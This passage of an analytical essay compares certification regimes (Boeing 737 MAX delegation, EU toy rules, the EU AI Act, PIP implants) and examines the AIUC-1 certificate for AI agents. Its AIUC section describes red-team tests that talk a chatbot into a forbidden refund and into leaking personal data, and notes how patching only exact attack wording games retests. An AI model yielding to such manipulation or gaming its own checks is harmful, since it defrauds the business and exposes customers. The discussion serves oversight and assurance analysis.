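FAA officials made the decision about the manual themselves rather than delegating it, and they got it wrong because they were thinking of the earlier, weaker version of MCAS. If the FAA had cancelled every delegation to Boeing in 2015 but still received the same documents, its engineers would have been judging an outdated design.

Some of the delegated checkers found the problem. In 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and about MCAS activating repeatedly, which is what happened in both crashes. Boeing colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted those concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA. These employees were competent, but their route to the regulator ran through their employer, and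 that route failed.

Boeing had a strong financial reason to keep that route narrow. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 with an option on 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing $200 million to nearly $400 million. A finding that a test pilot needed more than ten seconds to react is an obvious argument for simulator training.

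The pressure reached the representatives too. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Staff who felt pressured may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower, but the FAA already had reason for concern. In December 2015, it had settled 13 enforcement investigations against Boeing for an initial $12 million. Those cases included evidence that employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had represented Boeing instead. The settlement barred the two most senior people in Boeing's delegated unit from advocating for the company. Boeing redesigned MCAS three months later.

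Deliberate concealment doesn't explain everything. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the redesign, told the committee he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react to it. If that is true, others at Boeing knew these facts but Teal did not. A regulator that relies on such a company for information can be misinformed by its poor internal communication as well as by its bias.

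More information might not have prevented the crashes either. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, including one about lightning protection on the 787. If the FAA had known about the ten seconds, it would have had a reason to ask for changes, but it might not have insisted on them.

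The transport department's inspector general (DOT OIG) concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the structure of Boeing's delegated unit did not ensure adequate independence for its staff. In terms of the five roles behind a score, the FAA wrote the rules, Boeing's employees applied them, Boeing paid those employees and the FAA oversaw them. This division of labour does not specify who decides what the overseer sees, though it looks reasonable on paper.

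### The 2020 reform

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. The Senate Commerce Committee, which helped lead the drafting, called the Act a course correction on safety oversight.

The Act kept delegation but changed its conditions. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command, or face penalties. The FAA must approve the employees whom a large manufacturer appoints to its delegated unit, and the Act prohibits their supervisors from interfering with their work for the FAA. Before the FAA can delegate approval of a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

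These changes fit what went wrong with MCAS quite closely. Under the new rules, Boeing would have had to report both the 2012 simulator result and the 2016 redesign. But a duty to disclose is hard to enforce, because the regulator has to find out that the manufacturer withheld something. The rules against interference may therefore matter more in practice, since they give the FAA a better chance of hearing from a worried employee.

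Moving a test from the manufacturer back to the regulator does not fully solve the problem either. While recertifying the aircraft after the crashes, the FAA ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots react when MCAS fails, the same question Boeing's pilot had answered in 2012. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing inappropriately influenced those tests. The committee had a Republican chairman, so criticism of Boeing's relations with the FAA came from both parties.

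The evidence since the reform is mixed and only partly relevant. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found those processes "not effective". The audit covered how Boeing builds aircraft, not how the FAA approves their design, so it provides little evidence about whether manufacturers now disclose more. It does suggest that the FAA was still not a strong overseer of Boeing four years after the new law.

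### When a maker's word is enough

Manufacturers should still be able to certify some of their own products. Most goods are less dangerous than aircraft, so independently testing every kettle and T-shirt would cost a great deal and prevent little harm. Manufacturers also know their products best and already have the equipment to test them.

Toys in the European Union are an instructive case of self-certification because children use them. Luxembourg's guide for manufacturers, Portail Qualité's *Toy Safety in the EU*, sets out the procedure. Before selling a toy, the manufacturer signs a declaration that it meets all the safety requirements, and so takes legal responsibility for it. The company must keep the declaration for at least ten years. Authorities can request the supporting documents within 30 days, or sooner if there is a serious and immediate risk. An outside examination is one of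 two possible procedures, according to the European Commission, and European standards organisations write the technical details, so the toymaker doesn't set its own standard. The CE mark on the box is the manufacturer's claim, and national authorities must check that companies use it legitimately (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2014).

Since 2008 the United States has instead required manufacturers to have children's products tested by an outside laboratory that the consumer safety regulator accepts. The case for this system is that someone independent checks a toy before it reaches a child. Comparing recall counts would not settle which system works better, because an authority that inspects more shops finds more dangerous toys, so a high count may reflect good enforcement. The two markets also define toys differently and set different limits for chemicals.

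Economic incentives are a better guide to when self-declaration works. A company that considers only money will test its product properly if

chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught > money saved by cheating.

Suppose a toymaker can save €10,000 by skipping a safety test, and the authorities catch one such case in fifty. Getting caught must then cost more than €500,000 to make cheating unprofitable. If inspectors caught one case in five, the figure would fall to €50,000. Market surveillance, in which inspectors buy and test products, raises the chance of getting caught, while liability and compulsory recalls raise the cost. Without inspectors, penalties must be ruinous to deter cheating, but some penalty is needed however many inspectors there are.

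The Council of the EU says unsafe toys are still on sale, especially online. New EU rules put clearer duties on manufacturers, importers and online marketplaces. A foreign seller who ships directly to a customer is hard to inspect and harder to fine, so it makes sense to hold responsible somebody regulators can reach.

Energy Star's record fits the same calculation. LG and Haier sold large appliances that competitors could buy and measure, and both had a brand to protect and a legal address in the United States. The four companies GAO invented had rented mailboxes. Real fraudsters in their place could have sold a few thousand useless dehumidifiers and vanished before anyone tested one. Self-certification worked tolerably for known companies, but the approval procedure did not check whether an applicant was one.

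The 737 MAX doesn't fit so well. Boeing faced enormous costs if the aircraft crashed, and a crash was certain to bring investigators, so the company should have had an overwhelming incentive to get MCAS right. But the formula assumes that the company knows its product is defective, and many of the people who approved MCAS apparently believed it was safe. Liability doesn't deter a mistake that nobody recognises, though it may encourage a company to look harder for mistakes. Even if liability worked perfectly as a deterrent on average, a crash would be an unacceptable way to discover a defect. When a product can kill hundreds of people at once, someone other than the maker has to check it beforehand, and must be able to see the maker's test results without relying on the maker to say which ones matter.

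AI agents cover most of this range. The wholesaler's invoice agent is closer to a freezer than to an airliner, since a supplier who hasn't been paid will complain and the bank may recover a mistaken payment. A seller's own declaration could be good enough for such an agent if the seller had to pay for the mistakes, but sellers of free software usually don't. The licence on Microsoft's toolkit disclaims all warranties and liability, so if the toolkit gave an A to a deployment with no rules, the company would be embarrassed at most. A rival also can't do for the wholesaler what LG's competitors did for refrigerator buyers. It can download the toolkit and study the code, but it can't buy a copy of the wholesaler's agent, with its particular rules and connections, and count the invoices it gets wrong.

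## The EU AI Act and assessment by the provider

The wholesaler's invoice agent would need no assessment under the EU AI Act, because the Act doesn't treat paying invoices as a high-risk use. It does treat ranking job applicants as high-risk, but it leaves the assessment of a hiring agent to its provider, the company that develops the agent and sells it under its own name. The provider must carry out this assessment, whereas it could ignore NIST's voluntary framework. Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that most regulators around the world issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules.

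### From classification to the CE mark

A provider takes five steps before it can sell a high-risk system in the EU:

1. It decides whether the system is high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of products, such as lifts or medical devices, that EU law already subjects to outside assessment. Others are on a list of uses, Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.
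2. It makes the system meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and security. It also sets up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI.
3. It carries out a conformity assessment or applies to a notified body, an assessor that an EU state has designated for this work.
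4. It signs a declaration of conformity, keeps it for ten years and puts the CE mark on the system.
5. If the system is on the Annex III list, it usually has to register it in an EU database, most of which is public.

A provider can skip the assessment if it judges that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for instance because the system only does a narrow procedural task. It must still document its reasoning and register the system. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, removed the summary of that reasoning from the database entry. The public can now see which exception a provider has claimed but not why, although authorities can ask for the full reasoning. A provider can't claim an exception for a hiring agent that profiles applicants.

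The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who does the assessment in step 3:

| System | Assessor |
|---|---|
| Annex III areas other than biometrics, including hiring | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, if those standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
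| Regulated products such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

If a biometric system meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities would otherwise go to a notified body, a public supervisor assesses it instead. The Act also has an emergency exemption, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) covers.

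Providers in seven of the eight areas on the list always assess themselves, and those in the eighth sometimes can. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the share of systems that providers assess themselves, which may not be close to seven in eight. Providers in the seven areas also can't choose the stricter route, assessment by a notified body. A company could hire a private auditor to examine its hiring agent, but the Act offers no official certificate for it.

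Under the internal-control route in Annex VI, the provider must verify that its quality management system complies with the Act, examine its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verify that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. Annex VI doesn't require the people who do this to be different from those who built the system.

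The notified-body route is much more demanding. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation, and gives reasons for its decision. It gets full access to the training and test data where its task requires it, and must run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. It can examine the trained model only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means. After issuing a certificate, it carries out periodic audits.

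The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission assigns the notified body for a small group of systems, mainly biometric ones whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The notified body acts on the Commission's behalf, but the provider still pays it, so the arrangement falls just short of the highest level on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of auditor independence.

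### How a standard becomes the test

The Act's requirements are general. For example, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its provider must examine the data for bias. Harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the details. Once the Official Journal of the EU has published the references to these standards, systems that conform to them are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. An authority can still argue that a system breaks the law, but it must first overcome this presumption.

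Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs through a hiring agent, which shortlists 100 of the men and 82 of the women. The rates are 20% and 16.4%, so the women's rate is 0.82 times the men's. New York City's audit law for hiring software uses the same type of ratio. The agent would pass a standard that required a ratio of at least 0.8 and fail one that required 0.9. Suppose also that 100 of the women are over 50 and the agent shortlists four of them. Their rate is 4%, a fifth of the men's. If the standard only required a comparison of men with women, the provider could pass without calculating that figure.

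These numbers are invented, but somebody has to choose the real ones. Whoever writes the standard largely decides what the test is, even though the provider runs it and Parliament and the Council wrote the law. A joint committee of two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards, and companies supply many of its experts. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, called for more openness about how these standards are developed.

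CEN and CENELEC have also missed two deadlines for the standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked for them by April 2025, and it later extended the deadline to August 2025. By October 2026 the two bodies had published one standard, on quality management systems, and were still developing the rest. A quality management standard describes how a company should organise its work. It doesn't specify which groups of applicants a provider should compare or what ratio is acceptable.

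This delay has opposite effects on the two kinds of system. A provider of face recognition that can't rely on harmonised standards has to go to a notified body, unless the Commission has written substitute rules, called common specifications, and the provider applies them. A provider of a hiring agent assesses its own system whether or not standards exist. Without them, it uses the Act's general wording and picks its own ratio.

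### When the rules apply

The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to its recitals, the rules were postponed because standards and guidance were late, national authorities were set up late, and keeping to the original timetable risked a significant rise in costs. So providers of hiring agents do not have to carry out the assessment yet.

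Some systems will never need an assessment, because the rules cover a system already on the market before their new start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that sells the first copy of a hiring agent in November 2027 can go on selling the same model without an assessment as long as it leaves the design essentially alone. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes, perhaps including major improvements.

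Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment from the opposite position. She thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time.

### A hiring agent assesses itself

Take a software firm with annual sales of €20 million. It builds an agent that reads applications, ranks the candidates and invites the best to an interview, using a language model from another company. Employment is on the list and the agent profiles people, so it is high-risk and the firm must use internal control. Here is roughly what it writes, and who sees each document without having to ask:

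| Document | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation: design, data, test methods and results | The firm |
| Risk management file and quality procedures | The firm |
| Plan for monitoring the agent after sale | The firm |
| Instructions for use, including stated accuracy | Employers and the public |
| Declaration of conformity | Employers and the public |
| Database entry: name, purpose, short description | Employers and the public |

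The Act already let small and medium-sized firms simplify their technical documentation by using a form that the Commission is to provide. The amendment also lets them simplify parts of their quality management system, which only the smallest firms could do before.

Nobody outside the firm sees the 4% shortlisting rate for older women, or learns that the firm didn't calculate it. The instructions must state the agent's accuracy, but the firm chose the measure and the test cases. Outsiders don't see the tests the firm ran and left out, or who overruled whom before the firm issued the declaration. An employer could compare its own shortlists by age and sex, but one that hires ten people a year would have too few cases to notice a pattern.

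The firm may use another AI model to help check the agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated that a conventional internal audit combining a human team, a second agent built on the same family of models, and the provider's own logs would find 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. That figure depends on their assumptions, such as that 90% of the second agent's misses come from blind spots it shares with the first, so it isn't an estimate for any real firm. Their more robust result is that this audit would find nothing in half the classes of fault, whatever values they gave the two main assumptions.

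A national authority doesn't have to approve the agent before it goes on sale, but it can inspect it afterwards. It can demand the documentation and the training and test data at any time, and the source code if its other checks prove insufficient. A complaint could prompt an inspection, as could a report from the firm, which must notify the authority of serious incidents. According to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination would count. An equality body can also get the file, but since the amendment it has to ask the market surveillance authority for it, unless another law lets it ask the firm directly.

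All of these routes depend on somebody suspecting a problem. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the agent's role in the decision, but a single explanation won't reveal that the agent turned down 96 of 100 older women. And the firm is best placed to notice the incidents that it would have to report.

Updates raise a similar difficulty. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes the provider planned for in the original assessment generally don't count as substantial. If the supplier replaces the language model underneath the agent, the firm is the first to judge whether it had planned for that change.

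### Why the EU relies on providers

The main official reason for having providers assess their own systems is a shortage of competent assessors. Recital 125 of the Act accepts that outside assessment is important for complex, risky systems. But because professional certifiers' current experience is in product safety and AI poses different risks, it limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" and makes assessment by the provider the general rule. The Commission's 2021 proposal also argued that AI was changing quickly, that expertise in auditing it was only starting to accumulate, and that internal checks could work if authorities enforced the rules strongly afterwards.

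Cost is a weaker reason to let providers assess their own systems. In 2021 the Commission estimated that verification would cost €3,000 to €7,500 for a high-risk system that sells for about €170,000, or roughly 2% to 4% of the price. These are early estimates, and an assessor who ran thorough tests would surely charge more. But a buyer who spends €170,000 on software that decides who gets an interview might gladly pay a few thousand more for an independent assessment.

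The EU's data protection authorities disagreed with the Commission from the start. In a joint opinion in June 2021, they asked for outside assessment of high-risk AI as a general rule. The argument about missing expertise is also partly circular, since laboratories won't train people to assess hiring agents if no provider has to use an outside assessor. The amendment lists codes for the types of AI that a notified body can apply to assess, including one for "Agentic AI". But an assessor has to combine that code with one for biometrics or for a regulated product, because only those types need a notified body. Expertise in agents therefore won't make anyone an official assessor of hiring agents.

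The EU has so far not kept its promise of strong enforcement. The European Commission has acknowledged delays in designating both national authorities and assessment bodies. The Commission's argument for internal control also depends on strong enforcement, which is missing if the authorities are late.

The Act sets the maximum fine for breaking a provider's main obligations at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and smaller companies face whichever is lower. The software firm's maximum is €600,000. If it saves €60,000 by not testing its agent properly, cheating is profitable unless the chance of the maximum fine is above 10%. Lawsuits and lost customers would add to the cost of getting caught, but few first offenders get the maximum.

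### What a notified body missed at PIP

Outside assessment can fail badly too. Under EU law, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) needed a notified body's approval to sell its breast implants. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, which approved its quality system and later its design file. The file described medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone.

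TÜV visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and March 2008, and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or ordered a test of an implant. Comparing PIP's purchases of medical-grade silicone with the number of implants it sold could have exposed the fraud, as could cutting open a few implants from the warehouse. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. French authorities discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. By then around 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants.

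Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the EU what a notified body's duties were. In February 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to take all the necessary steps only if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The Court left liability towards patients to national law, and Schmitt lost in Germany that June. In France, the highest civil court overturned a judgment in 2018 that had cleared TÜV, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that the company had been negligent.

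TÜV's defence was that PIP had deceived it too, which is true. But a check that works only when the company is honest adds little to the company's own declaration. It may even do harm, because surgeons and patients trust a product more when an outsider has approved it. TÜV was a separate organisation, so it would rank fairly high on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of who controls the auditor. But they grade an audit by its weakest element, and nearly all of TÜV's evidence came from PIP.

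The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which has applied since May 2021, dealt with these failures. Notified bodies must now audit manufacturers at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, during which they must test samples of the product. National authorities and the Commission also examine the notified bodies more closely.

The AI Act's Annex VII lacks several of these rules. It requires periodic audits but sets no minimum frequency, and after certification the notified body is allowed but not required to carry out further tests. It also doesn't mention unannounced audits, so a company that sells face recognition isn't subject under Annex VII to the surprise inspections that a breast implant manufacturer must expect. The software equivalent of PIP's industrial silicone would be to show the assessor one model and sell another. A surprise test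 of the version that customers use would catch that, and it would often be cheaper than a trip to a factory.

Even so, PIP isn't a good argument for letting providers assess their own hiring agents. TÜV didn't ask to see things it had the right to see, and the EU could fix that by requiring outside assessors to ask. Internal control has no outside assessor who could be given that duty.

The medical device reform also required existing devices to be reassessed under stricter rules, but there weren't enough notified bodies to do it, so in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device. The Commission would face the same problem if it used its power under Article 43 to bring hiring agents and other listed systems under the notified-body route, which it can do without a new law unless Parliament or the Council objects. Before it does so, it must consider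 how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Authorities can judge how well internal control works only by opening providers' files, and the official capacity to assess hiring agents is currently zero.

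## AIUC-1, a certificate whose author also tests and arranges insurance

Sellers of AI agents, including hiring agents, can apply for a private certificate called AIUC-1. A startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched it in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million in a round led by the investor Nat Friedman and planned to sell insurance, audits and certification for agents. One co-founder, Rune Kvist, had been the first product hire at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Another, Rajiv Dattani, had been chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI.

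### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC divides the standard into six domains:

- *data and privacy*: safeguards against leaks of personal data and trade secrets;
- *security*: regular simulated attacks on the agent, and limits on automated probing;
- *safety*: blocks on harmful answers and on topics outside the agent's job;
- *reliability*: measures against made-up answers and unauthorised use of tools;
- *accountability*: named owners, plans for failures, and logs of what the system did;
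- *society*: guardrails against use of the agent for cyberattacks or catastrophic harm.

The domains contain about 50 requirements, some mandatory and some optional, which AIUC revises every quarter. Certified vendors undergo a full audit once a year and technical tests at least once a quarter. In those tests, AIUC puts the vendor's agent through thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, according to Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC approved.

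The tests are the best part of the scheme. AIUC needs a working agent to attack, whereas Microsoft's program gives an A to a deployment with no rules and no agent. AIUC also tests every product it certifies four times a year, whereas TÜV Rheinland never tested a PIP implant. The testing is thinner in some domains. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy the safety and society requirements that call for judgment. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a society requirement to "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse, but documenting guardrails is very different from implementing them.

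A vendor that releases a new version every two weeks will put out six or seven in the three months between tests. The vendor's own procedures have to catch any problems in the versions that aren't tested, and the yearly audit checks that those procedures exist.

### One certification, step by step

The newsletter Why You Should Join, which recommends startups to job seekers and is very favourable to AIUC, follows an imaginary customer-service chatbot through the process. The chatbot can open support tickets, issue refunds and read customers' earlier conversations. Combined with the division of labour in Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), the steps are these:

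1. *Scoping.* The vendor and AIUC list the chatbot's tools, the data it can reach and the decisions that need a human. The list determines what AIUC will test.
2. *Finding and closing gaps.* AIUC's staff collect policies and technical documents, point out what is missing and help the vendor to supply it.
3. *Testing.* AIUC attacks the chatbot and talks it into a full refund that company policy forbids. It also gets the chatbot to reveal personal data. The vendor adds a human check on large refunds and strips personal data from the files the chatbot reads, and AIUC repeats the failed tests until the chatbot passes.
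4. *Audit.* An approved audit firm, which the vendor chooses, examines the evidence. It might check that somebody signs off each new version and that the company has a plan for harmful answers.
5. *Certificate.* AIUC issues it, and the vendor shows it to customers along with the audit report.
6. *Insurance.* The vendor can now buy a policy against the chatbot's mistakes from an insurer that works with AIUC, with cover of up to $50 million.

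Schellman estimates that the process takes most organisations four to eight weeks. The vendor pays AIUC for the programme and presumably pays for the auditor too, either directly or as part of the package.

Step 3 needs some care because a chatbot can pass a retest and still be vulnerable. Suppose AIUC launches 1,000 attacks and 40 succeed. The vendor blocks those 40, and they all fail when AIUC runs them again. The chatbot has now withstood all 1,000 attacks, but if the vendor only blocked the exact wording of those 40, a fresh set might succeed almost as often as the first. A human check on large refunds is a much better repair because it works whatever the attacker writes. The next quarter's tests could show which kind of repair the vendor made, as long as AIUC writes new attacks each time.

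### One company in most of the roles

Zeltser raises three objections to this arrangement. Two of them also apply to SOC 2, the accountants' examination of data protection.

AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which product counts as one and which of its tools and data connections to certify. The seller of the invoice agent could certify the version that works through the logged gateway and leave out the direct database connection. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which tools and model versions the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

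The vendor also chooses the auditor, and auditors want to be hired again next year. AIUC's scheme partly addresses this because AIUC does all the testing, so a vendor can shop around for a lenient auditor but not a lenient tester. According to the show notes for the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, with Dattani and Danny Manimbo of Schellman, nobody can turn the certificate into a cheap commodity, because an agent either passes thousands of attacks or doesn't. Relying on a single tester makes AIUC's own strictness more important.

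Zeltser considers the third objection the most important, and credits Zack Korman with arguing that AIUC's combination of roles creates conflicts of interest at every step. Schellman holds certification roles under both AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, so the two schemes are easy to compare:

| Role | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the requirements | ISO and IEC | AIUC, with outside contributors |
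| Examines documents and evidence | Certification body | Audit firm |
| Tests the agent's behaviour | Nobody has to | AIUC |
| Issues the certificate | Certification body | AIUC |
| Pays | The organisation | The vendor |
| Approves the assessors | Accreditation bodies | AIUC |

ANAB, an American accreditation body that doesn't sell certificates, approved Schellman for ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC, which needs auditors in order to sell its programme, approved Schellman for AIUC-1. If Schellman became too lax, or so strict that it drove vendors away, only AIUC could act within the scheme, and AIUC earns money from each vendor.

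According to a consultancy's listing on Amazon's AWS Marketplace, AIUC-1's impartiality rules bar an audit firm from also helping a client prepare. It's a good rule, but AIUC itself does both. Its staff help the vendor close the gaps in step 2 and test the result in step 3, so a failed test can reflect badly on their own advice. Schellman says its assessments are free of conflicts of interest, but that covers only step 4, and even there the client chose the firm.

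The requirements can create business for their author. One, D002, requires vendors to have independent third parties check for made-up answers at least every three months, and AIUC sells tests on that schedule. Frequent outside testing is sensible for software that changes so quickly, and a university would probably have written much the same rule. But a vendor who thought the rule excessive would have to complain to AIUC, which profits from it.

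### Who loses money when a certified agent fails

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason not to certify bad agents, because AIUC bears the losses those agents cause. Ordinary auditors lack this incentive, a weakness that credit ratings paid for by the rated company also had. Why You Should Join calls AIUC's incentive "skin in the game" and treats it as the main reason to put the standard, the audit and the insurance in one company.

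The same newsletter's account of how AIUC earns its money undermines the argument. An outside insurer issues the policy, collects the premium and pays the claims. AIUC receives a commission on the premiums and may receive a further commission if the policies meet targets for both losses and volume. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) likewise describes traditional insurers as backing the policy. Neither account describes AIUC paying claims.

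Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose 20 vendors each pay a premium of $100,000, so the insurer collects $2 million a year. AIUC gets 15% of that, or $300,000, plus a bonus of 5%, or $100,000, if claims stay low. It also charges each vendor $40,000 for certification, which is the middle of the range that the newsletter gives for a SOC 2 audit. Then one agent fails badly and claims come to $5 million:

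| | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC: certification fees | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| AIUC: commission | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| AIUC: bonus | $100,000 | $0 |
| AIUC: total income | $1,200,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Insurer: premiums after commission, minus claims | $1,600,000 | −$3,300,000 |

The good year assumes no claims. In the bad year, the insurer loses $3.3 million, while AIUC's income falls by about 8%. If a 21st vendor applies with a doubtful agent, certifying and insuring it would bring AIUC $55,000 in fees and commission. Refusing makes financial sense for that year only if the agent would raise the chance of losing the $100,000 bonus by at least roughly 55 percentage points, and few single agents would raise it that much. The volume target gives AIUC another reason to accept the vendor.

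Milliman, an actuarial consultancy, notes that insurers frequently share losses with intermediaries who underwrite on their behalf, through profit shares or commissions that vary with claims. If AIUC's commission fell steeply after a year of high claims, the founders would have a much better argument. AIUC could strengthen its case considerably by publishing its commission terms.

AIUC also has more to lose than one year's bonus. An insurer that kept paying claims on agents AIUC had passed could raise its prices or end the partnership, and AIUC would have trouble finding another insurer. So insurance probably does discipline AIUC, but indirectly, because the insurer has its own money at risk and so has a reason to examine AIUC's tests. How well this works depends on how closely the insurer examines them.

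None of this helps when a certified vendor buys no insurance. Ada, which makes customer-service agents, used its AIUC-1 certificate in 2025 to win over a large social media company. The first insurance policy tied to the standard came in February 2026, so no insurer had taken on any risk under the scheme when Ada's customer relied on the certificate.

### Insurance in place of hired auditors

Lawyers have made a broader version of the insurance argument. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), which the legal research group LawAI republished, discusses several American proposals for certifying the companies that build the most advanced AI models. The state would license private verifiers to do the certifying. Under most of the proposals, the developer would choose and pay its verifier, which gives the verifier a financial reason to be lenient. The article proposes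 compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk stands to lose its own money if the assessment is wrong.

Like an auditor, an insurer depends on its customers for income, and a developer could shop around for the cheapest policy. But an insurer that underestimates a risk to win a customer has to pay the claims, while a lenient auditor keeps its fee and may lose only some of its reputation.

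AIUC's model resembles this proposal but lacks two of its main features. The company that assesses the agent does not put its own capital at risk, and the insurance is optional. Neely (2026) claims in *AIUC $40m* that "an uninsurable agent is an undeployable one", but at present that is true only where the buyer insists on insurance. A vendor that AIUC or its insurer turns down can still sell to buyers who don't, whereas a compulsory scheme would require it to fix its agent or stop selling it.

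Compulsory insurance also has limits. An insurer cares about losses only up to the maximum it has agreed to pay. Neely, a consultant who supports the AIUC model, gives the example of a $20 coding agent that causes $200 million of damage. With cover of $50 million, the insurer would pay the same for that accident as for one a quarter of the size, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger one. Liability insurance also pays only when somebody can make a legal claim, so the insurer would pay nothing if a chatbot gave slightly wrong advice to 100,000 people and none of them noticed.

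Pricing is also a problem for now. Insurers set car premiums using data from millions of past accidents, but they have little loss data for AI agents and would have to rely heavily on tests like AIUC's, so it would still matter who writes the tests. Even so, compulsory insurance would give insurers a good reason to commission tests that predict losses and to stop using those that don't.

### What changed in 2026

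In February, ElevenLabs, which sells AI voices and voice agents, became the first company to hold an insurance policy tied to AIUC-1. The policy covers financial losses from made-up answers and data leaks. This supported the founders' argument, because an established insurer now had money at risk on a certified agent, but it did not change AIUC's own share of the risk. Agent Insured's *AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs milestone* points out that Europe still needed an equivalent.

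AIUC also gave some of the work to outsiders. According to the newsletter's 2025 account, AIUC reviews the vendor's policies and procedures and tests the agent. Schellman took on auditing the evidence in February 2026 and for a while was the only approved firm. Coalfire (2026), a cybersecurity company, announced provisional approval in May, and Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced full approval on 4 November. The British standards body BSI now offers the audit as well.

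This answers part of the objection about combined roles, since AIUC no longer judges the paperwork, but it strengthens the objection about choosing auditors. While Schellman was the only approved auditor, a vendor that found it too strict could not switch to another. Now the vendor can ask several firms for quotes, and a firm that wants the business can hint that it will be quick.

Other organisations associated their names with the certificate. In June the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association that had helped to develop AIUC-1, added it to its STAR Registry of security assessments. KPMG became the first of the four largest accounting firms to have an AI product certified under AIUC-1. In November Bramwell (2026) reported in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* that BlackLine was the first company to get the certificate for a platform that uses agents to run financial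 operations. BlackLine's platform is close to what the wholesaler needs, so the purchasing manager may well come across AIUC-1 on a sales page soon.

AIUC's group of outside security leaders also grew. Schellman reported more than 60 members when it became an auditor, and the group had passed 250 by the time of KPMG's announcement. Many members work for companies that buy AI agents and have good reason to want strict requirements, which makes them a useful counterweight to the vendors who pay for certificates. They can advise AIUC on what the standard should require, but AIUC still runs the tests and decides who passes.

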